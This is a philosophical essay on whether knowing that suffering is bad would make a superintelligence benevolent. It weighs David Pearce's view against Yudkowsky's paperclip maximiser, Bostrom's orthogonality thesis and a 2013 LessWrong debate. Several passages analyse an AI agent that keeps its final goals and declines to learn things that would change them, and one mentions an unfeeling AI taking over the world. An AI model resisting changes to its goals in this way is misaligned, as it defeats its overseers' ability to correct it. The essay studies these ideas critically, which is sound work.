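Suppose a mind meets every condition for knowing that suffering is bad. It can suffer, it has suffered, and it is sure that the cook's burn is as real an evil as any burn of its own. Pearce's last step is to claim that such a mind would want to help her. His hope depends on this step, but ordinary life gives plenty of reason to doubt it, since most people have at some time hurt somebody while knowing it was bad.

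### Feeling the burn as she does

In his 2012 essay, Pearce himself grants that benevolence and intelligence look unrelated, and that there is nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent God or a superintelligence that cares about nobody. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and harm people even though they know their victims suffer.

His answer is about what it takes to understand another mind. It runs roughly as follows:

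1. How intelligent a mind is depends partly on how well it represents the world.
2. The world includes how the cook's burn feels to her, as well as the state of her skin and nerves.
3. Representation comes in degrees. A sociopath who knows only *that* she is in pain represents her pain badly.
4. To represent it perfectly, a mind would have to feel it as she does.
5. A mind that felt her pain as its own could not wantonly hurt her.
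6. A full-spectrum superintelligence would represent everyone's experience perfectly.
7. So it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

Pearce supports the fifth step with the example of mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happen to somebody else. He writes that if you cut yourself in front of a mirror-touch synaesthete, she may feel a stab of pain as acute as yours. He thinks this makes deliberate unkindness in effect biologically impossible for her, and that a superintelligence could have a far more general version of the same capacity.

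Pearce doesn't expect a superintelligence to be especially fond of human beings, and he finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want meat-eating humans to go on living as they do now. It might turn human bodies into something much happier and cleverer. He also allows that mirror-touch synaesthetes could be "evil" in the sense that they feel the pain they see in others but can't reason well enough to act for the good of all sentient beings. So feeling other people's pain isn't enough for the benevolence he hopes for, and the mind must also reason impartially about pain it isn't observing.

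Pearce also admits something that is hard to reconcile with the fifth step. Brain scanners might soon give people a kind of telepathy, and he expects that most relationships would then collapse in acrimony, because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. If the cook could feel her master's contempt for servants exactly as he feels it, she would understand him better and probably like him less. Pearce may be right to blame the limitations of human minds for this, but it shows that accurately representing someone's point of view can lead to hostility when the state represented is something other than pain.

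### Jane's hamburger

In 2013 Pearce defended his view against Yudkowsky and several others on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The discussion was prompted by *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by crazy88 and a co-author, a guide to how an ideally rational agent would choose. In one of its examples, Jane is deciding what to order in an unfamiliar restaurant. The monkfish is delicious if the chef is good and terrible if he isn't, while the hamburger is edible, and better than going hungry, either way. Jane has no idea how good the chef is. If she follows the cautious rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, she will order the hamburger. The guide takes her preferences as given, and its definition of a utility function doesn't restrict what she may prefer.

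Pearce, a vegan, objected that nobody had considered the cow. A hamburger gives only slightly more pleasure than a veggie burger, while having one's throat cut is horrifying. He argued that an ideal agent would not let a weak preference override a much stronger one merely because the weak one was her own. He presented this as a point about rationality that even someone who rejected moral realism should accept.

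Yudkowsky replied that Jane has no false beliefs. She doesn't have to think that she is more important than a cow to work out which action will lead to her eating the most burgers, and take it. Pearce answered that her model of the world is inaccurate, because an accurate one would involve grasping every first-person perspective and weighing them all impartially. To Yudkowsky, an accurate model is one that makes accurate predictions, and Jane could predict everything the cow will feel and do and still want to eat burgers.

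The disagreement is over whether fully understanding suffering is the same as giving it its proper weight. Ordinarily the two are separate. For example, a doctor may understand two patients' symptoms equally well and still have to decide which of them to treat first. Pearce believes that a mind that fully grasped the cow's terror would already be giving it its proper weight, but he has to show this.

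Pearce's better argument compares the cow to Jane's future self. A young woman who raids her pension fund ignores the strong preference of the old woman she will become not to be destitute, partly because she can't feel that preference now. Most people would call this irrational as well as sad. Pearce asked why it should be any more rational to ignore a cow's preference for the same reason. One participant answered that treating a whole person as a single agent isn't arbitrary, since a person can make and keep agreements, which neither her left hand nor the totality of sentient beings can do. That explains why it is convenient to count agents as we do, but not why the young woman should care about the old one. Still, someone who accepts the comparison could conclude, against Pearce, that a person who truly didn't care about her old age would be making no mistake either.

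### The paperclip maximiser discovers agony

Jane is human and presumably has some sympathy for cows. Yudkowsky's harder example was an artificial agent whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom (2012) also uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will*, along with a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks such machines would be easier to build than one with human values.

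Pearce began with a man who loves paperclips. Scientists could presumably give someone this passion by stimulating his brain's reward centres whenever he thought of paperclips. If he was clever, he would study neuroscience and find out where the passion came from. Drugs that blocked dopamine and the brain's opioid receptors would make paperclips look like bits of wire again, because they had seemed valuable only because of the pleasure he associated with them. Pearce argued that agony is bad in itself, so no similar discovery could make it seem neutral.

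The agent Yudkowsky had in mind has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It feels no pleasure in paperclips and doesn't believe they are important. If a machine can calculate which actions would produce the most paperclips, its designers can connect that calculation to motors that carry out those actions. Anyone who thinks that knowing suffering is bad would stop such an agent has to explain at what point that knowledge would start to determine its actions, however its designers built it.

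Pearce then asked what would happen if the agent stumbled on consciousness and discovered what agony is like. He argued that this would be one of the most important discoveries it could make about the natural world, and that intelligent minds revise their basic assumptions when they meet something so unexpected. He didn't see how its goals could stay the same, and wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it".

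The other participants raised several objections to this claim. One replied that anybody who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood how wonderful paperclips are. The point of the joke is that a person can accuse anyone who doesn't share his values of failing to understand them. Pearce answered that he had seen no evidence of any scale of felt value other than pleasure and pain. If he is right, the two accusations are not equivalent, but his claim also requires that understanding a felt value makes a mind share it.

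Yudkowsky argued that the agent could understand everything about human happiness, including why Pearce writes about it as he does, by breaking the brain into parts and modelling them. Pearce could reply that this leaves out what happiness is like. But if he also says that nobody truly knows a state without being moved by it, he will never know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, since he would have to want paperclips above everything else. Yudkowsky thought this was an odd use of "know". He had once written a villain who wanted to kill people, and knew exactly why the villain wanted to without wanting it himself.

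Another participant imagined a Satan for cows, who has lived through a simulation of being slaughtered, has studied the subject for centuries, and gives no weight to the cow's wish to live. Pearce denied that such a being is possible because he thought the idea contained a hidden contradiction, but he didn't derive it.

One man also offered himself as a counterexample, saying that he had burned ants with a magnifying glass, believed they were suffering, and enjoyed it partly for that reason. Pearce replied that the man had misrepresented the ants' experience, because panic is not enjoyable and his own pleasure had distorted his idea of what they felt. Pearce said that electrically stimulating a certain part of a man's brain could make him find everything funny, even his own child drowning, and that his amusement would be a failure to see what was happening.

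Pearce's reply works for some cases. A father who laughs at his suffering child because he thinks the child is having fun has the facts wrong. But a cruel person usually doesn't think his victim is having fun. A man who gloats over his rival's toothache would stop if he learned that it didn't hurt, so his pleasure depends on representing the toothache as painful. Pearce could say that the man represents the pain only faintly, and perhaps that is true of everyone who is cruel. But we would need an independent measure of how well a person understands a pain, since otherwise Pearce could count anybody's cruelty as proof that they hadn't understood.

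Pearce also said that if the artificial agent were conscious, and the thought of too few paperclips caused it anguish far beyond anything a human can feel, it would be entitled, on his view, to put its anguish before human despair. So the fully informed minds that he expects to agree might, in some circumstances, agree to make paperclips.

### Whether the attraction is in the feeling

Yudkowsky thought he knew where Pearce had gone wrong, because he had grown up reading Pearce and had held a similar view until 2003. In his view, a happy person's brain contains instructions to seek more of the same. She can't observe them as instructions and notices only that happiness seems mysteriously attractive. When she imagines another mind that knows about her happiness, she imagines it feeling the attraction too. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky describes a similar mistake on the covers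 of old science fiction magazines, which showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists presumably thought of the women as attractive in themselves and never asked what would attract an insect.

Pearce replied that feeling and motivation can occur separately. He had heard that injected heroin produces bliss without desire. He also said that researchers can produce pleasure without motivation by blocking the brain's dopamine system and stimulating opioid receptors in two small regions, and that they can do the reverse to produce desire without pleasure. If so, bliss isn't merely how a brain registers its own motivation. Yudkowsky answered that the memory of the bliss still makes people want the drug again, and that a being who could no longer want anything might not be happy in any sense we would recognise.

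Pearce's evidence is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but it also weakens his own case. If a person can feel bliss and want nothing, then knowing bliss firsthand doesn't guarantee wanting it. His example concerns pleasure, and agony may be different. Gularte argues that nobody can be indifferent to their own suffering. But even if Gularte is right, Pearce can't rely on a general rule that anyone who feels a value must be moved by it.

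### What knowledge would change

The dispute is easier to follow with a simple formula. Let an agent choose whichever action it expects to score highest on

*V = P + wS*

where *P* is the number of paperclips, *S* is the amount of suffering prevented, and *w* is how many paperclips the agent would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. The paperclip maximiser is an agent with *w* = 0.

Suppose the agent runs a factory in which people bend hot wire by hand. Buying them gloves would prevent 40 units of suffering but slow the work to 950 paperclips a day. At first the agent expects 1,000 a day without gloves, but then it learns more about burns and realises that burned workers go home early.

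| Plan | *P* | *S* | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 950 | 40 | 950 | 1,030 |
| No gloves, if burns don't slow anyone down | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No gloves, if burned workers go home | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The paperclip maximiser withholds the gloves while it knows little about pain, and buys them after it learns how people react to burns. Its *w* is still 0, though an observer might think that it had learned compassion. If it later finds a cheap way of forcing burned workers to stay at their benches, the figure without gloves goes back up to 1,000, and it takes the gloves away. Any agent with *w* above 1.25, such as one with *w* = 2, would let the workers keep them.

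Everything the agent learns about burns, however detailed, affects the figures it enters for *P* and *S*. But *w* isn't a prediction, so no observation can show that it is wrong. In this sense, perfect knowledge of suffering could leave the agent's goals unchanged.

The formula doesn't prove that Pearce is mistaken, because it assumes that information and motivation are separate, and he denies this for information about suffering. He would say that a mind has to feel 40 units of suffering to know what they are, and that a mind that feels them can't keep *w* at 0. His view therefore requires that nobody can learn what agony is without acquiring a new goal.

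The agent would also have a reason to avoid learning in that way. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent with *w* = 2 would be a poor successor by the paperclip maximiser's current standard, because it would settle for 950 paperclips when it could have 1,000. If the maximiser foresaw that feeling a burn would change it in this way, it would decline to feel one. It might decline even if it was very curious about burns, unless the knowledge would gain it more paperclips than the change would lose.

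Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it, or because one of its goals was to become compassionate. A related case, more useful to the realist, is an agent whose final goal is to do whatever is objectively good, but which doesn't yet know what that is. Its *w* is a provisional estimate, and learning that suffering is bad would raise it. Realism would make a great difference to this agent, and some people may be rather like it. But the agent cares about suffering because it already wanted to do good.

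One of Pearce's allies on the forum tried to show that every effective agent must have such a goal. He argued that an agent must be rational to make paperclips efficiently, so it must value rationality and therefore objectivity. It would then notice that paperclips aren't objectively special. The reply was that the agent can value rationality purely as a way of getting paperclips. Its desire for them didn't depend on their being special, so learning that they aren't gives it no reason to stop making them.

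### Who feels the pull

Pain evidently motivates the person who has it, but for Pearce's argument to work, it must also motivate minds that know about the cook's burn and aren't burned themselves. Another participant in the exchange separated two questions. The first is whether anyone can fully feel anguish without wanting it to stop. The second is whether a mind must have that feeling to know all the facts about someone else's anguish. Pearce needs to answer no to the first and yes to the second, and even those answers aren't quite enough to make the argument work.

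Suppose the paperclip maximiser runs a complete simulation of the cook to predict her precisely, and the simulated cook really suffers. One participant argued that we should then say the agent is in pain, because part of it is, just as we say a person is in pain when only part of her brain produces the feeling. Another replied that this would not change what the agent did. The simulated cook would want the pain to stop, but the agent would carry on as before unless she had some control over its plans or motors.

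Human beings are different, perhaps because they understand others with much the same equipment they use to feel and act for themselves. In 2019 G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the extract from Pearce on the blog Qualia Computing, objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would work the same way. Without that assumption, he saw no reason to expect empathy. A commenter named algekalipso replied that an unfeeling AI could take over the world, and that the argument gives no reason to stop worrying about one. The commenter claimed only that a mind doesn't count as *full-spectrum* unless it understands every point of view at least as well as we understand our own. Such a mind, algekalipso added, would not be under the illusion that persons are separate, and so, if rational, would aim at the well-being of all.

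This position is more defensible, but it now depends largely on a definition. Full-spectrum superintelligences, as Pearce defines them, would feel what others feel, which doesn't show that intelligence tends to develop in that direction.

The case that best suits Pearce is an agent that, like a mirror-touch synaesthete, feels the cook's burn in its own hand. There are now two pains, and the agent wants the one it feels to stop. It can stop that pain by bringing the cook a painkiller or by looking away. A nurse with mirror-touch synaesthesia might become more attentive to her patients or ask for a desk job, and the pain in her hand wouldn't determine which.

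Pearce can say that a mind that looks away has stopped understanding. That is true on his account of understanding, but then something else must keep the mind looking. It might be a sense that everyone's pain matters equally, and that the cook's pain will be just as bad when nobody is sharing it. This is the claim that pain gives reasons to everyone, which a consistent egoist can resist. Sharing the cook's pain for an hour wouldn't force him to accept it. He would learn how bad the pain was for her, but he could respond only with relief that he no longer felt it.

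### Pearce's concession

In a later discussion on the same forum, Pearce drew a distinction missing from the first exchange, between biological minds, which have a pain-pleasure axis, and hypothetical paperclip maximisers. He thought there was a strong case that rational biological minds would tend to phase out suffering wherever they could reach it. He still struggled with the idea of a *superintelligent* paperclip maximiser, but agreed that if one was feasible, the orthogonality thesis was most likely true.

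He also said that minds better at taking other perspectives are not guaranteed to act accordingly, and that greater empathy only makes it more likely. His example was factory farming, which has kept growing while people have become more concerned about animals. He expected laboratory-grown meat to do more to end it than this concern.

These remarks considerably change Pearce's 2012 claim that a full-spectrum superintelligence *couldn't* wantonly hurt anyone. The claim about actual feeling minds is now that more understanding tends to make them kinder, which is a question for psychology and history. Human history gives it some support, but humans evolved to need one another's help, so we may be an unusually favourable case. A clever species that suffered as we do but had always lived alone would be a better test. Pearce hasn't abandoned the larger hope. He relied on felt value again in 2025,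 when he told Joy that his view runs counter to the orthogonality thesis, but nothing he has said since 2013 removes the need to explain how one mind's pain becomes another's goal.

### What the orthogonality thesis allows

Bostrom formulates the orthogonality thesis so that a moral realist can accept it. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He grants that some combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very simple system couldn't have very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also leaves open which combinations are likely. A digital copy of a human brain might well inherit human concerns, in which case its kindness would come from its origins.

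The obvious objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would acquire certain beliefs about value, and that these beliefs would motivate it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate without a desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. But Bostrom's defense doesn't depend on Hume's view. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or a powerful planning system might be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully comprehend without acting on them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

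Sprigge thinks that objective value by its nature attracts the will. If he is right, no mind could fully grasp the badness of agony and feel no inclination to end it. Bostrom can accept this as long as some highly intelligent minds don't fully grasp that badness. But Sprigge's view makes realism easier to refute, because anyone convinced that a mind *could* fully grasp agony and remain unmoved would have to conclude that agony isn't objectively bad in his sense. A realist who ties value to motivation less closely can admit that such minds are possible and say that they overlook a reason to act.

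Bostrom quotes a case from Parfit that is a bigger problem for Pearce than the paperclip maximiser. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what happens to him as much as anyone would. On Monday he will happily choose surgery without anaesthetic on Tuesday to avoid a slight headache on Wednesday.

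This man has an axis of pain and pleasure, so Pearce can't set him aside as he does the hypothetical machines. He has suffered terribly on many Tuesdays and may remember every one of them. On other days he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, though he knows at first hand what it is like. Perhaps nobody is like this. Pearce could also say that on Monday the man no longer represents Tuesday's pain well enough, but by that standard hardly anyone would understand pain they weren't having.

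Parfit thought the man's preferences were irrational. For an antirealist like Street, the man is very strange but not mistaken, provided that his indifference fits with everything else he values. Bostrom doesn't take sides. His argument requires only that the man could be highly intelligent, which is plausible because he can plan his surgery flawlessly.

### Truth, rationality and what agents want

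Realism about suffering might constrain agents in three ways, and much of the argument between Pearce and his critics comes from moving between them.

| What realism constrains | What goes wrong if an agent doesn't care | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | Nothing, unless he also denies that suffering is bad, in which case he is mistaken | Unpleasantness is a felt quality, sufferers are aware of its badness, and the badness is objective |
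| What is rational | He fails to respond to a reason that he has | Suffering gives reasons to everyone, and ignoring such reasons is irrational |
| What agents want | He can't exist, if he is intelligent and fully informed | Full knowledge of suffering always produces a desire to end it |

The arguments about experience support at most the constraint on truth. If suffering reveals an objective badness, the nihilist is wrong about his burned hand, whatever he does about it. The arguments that suffering gives everyone reasons go further. If one of them works, the master of the household ignores a real reason when he leaves the cook in pain.

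Whether he is also *irrational* depends on what rationality requires. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if harming cows is bad, a rational person ought to believe it, and that someone who believes it ought, other things being equal, not to harm them. This seems right as far as it goes. The reply was that rationality alone doesn't tell us whether there are such moral facts, so Pearce can't use it to show that Jane should skip the hamburger. Even if there are such facts, people use "rational" in different ways. On Parfit's use, an agent who recognises a reason and ignores it may be irrational, while on the guide's use he is irrational only if he pursues his own goals badly.

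The earlier steps do not support the constraint on what agents want. A person can accept that suffering is objectively bad, that this gives everyone reasons, and that ignoring those reasons is irrational, and still expect some intelligent agents to ignore them. To rule out such agents, Pearce also needs the claim that full knowledge always motivates, but his evidence for this comes from creatures in which evolution had already linked empathy to motivation.

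Carlsmith objects that direct access to non-natural badness implies predictions about the moral beliefs of aliens and AI systems. AI systems trained on human writing would be a poor test of these predictions, since they would call suffering bad whether or not they had any access to its badness. Agreement from a species that had never met us would be much stronger evidence, but only about what that species believes. Like us, it could be convinced that agony is bad and still run factory farms.
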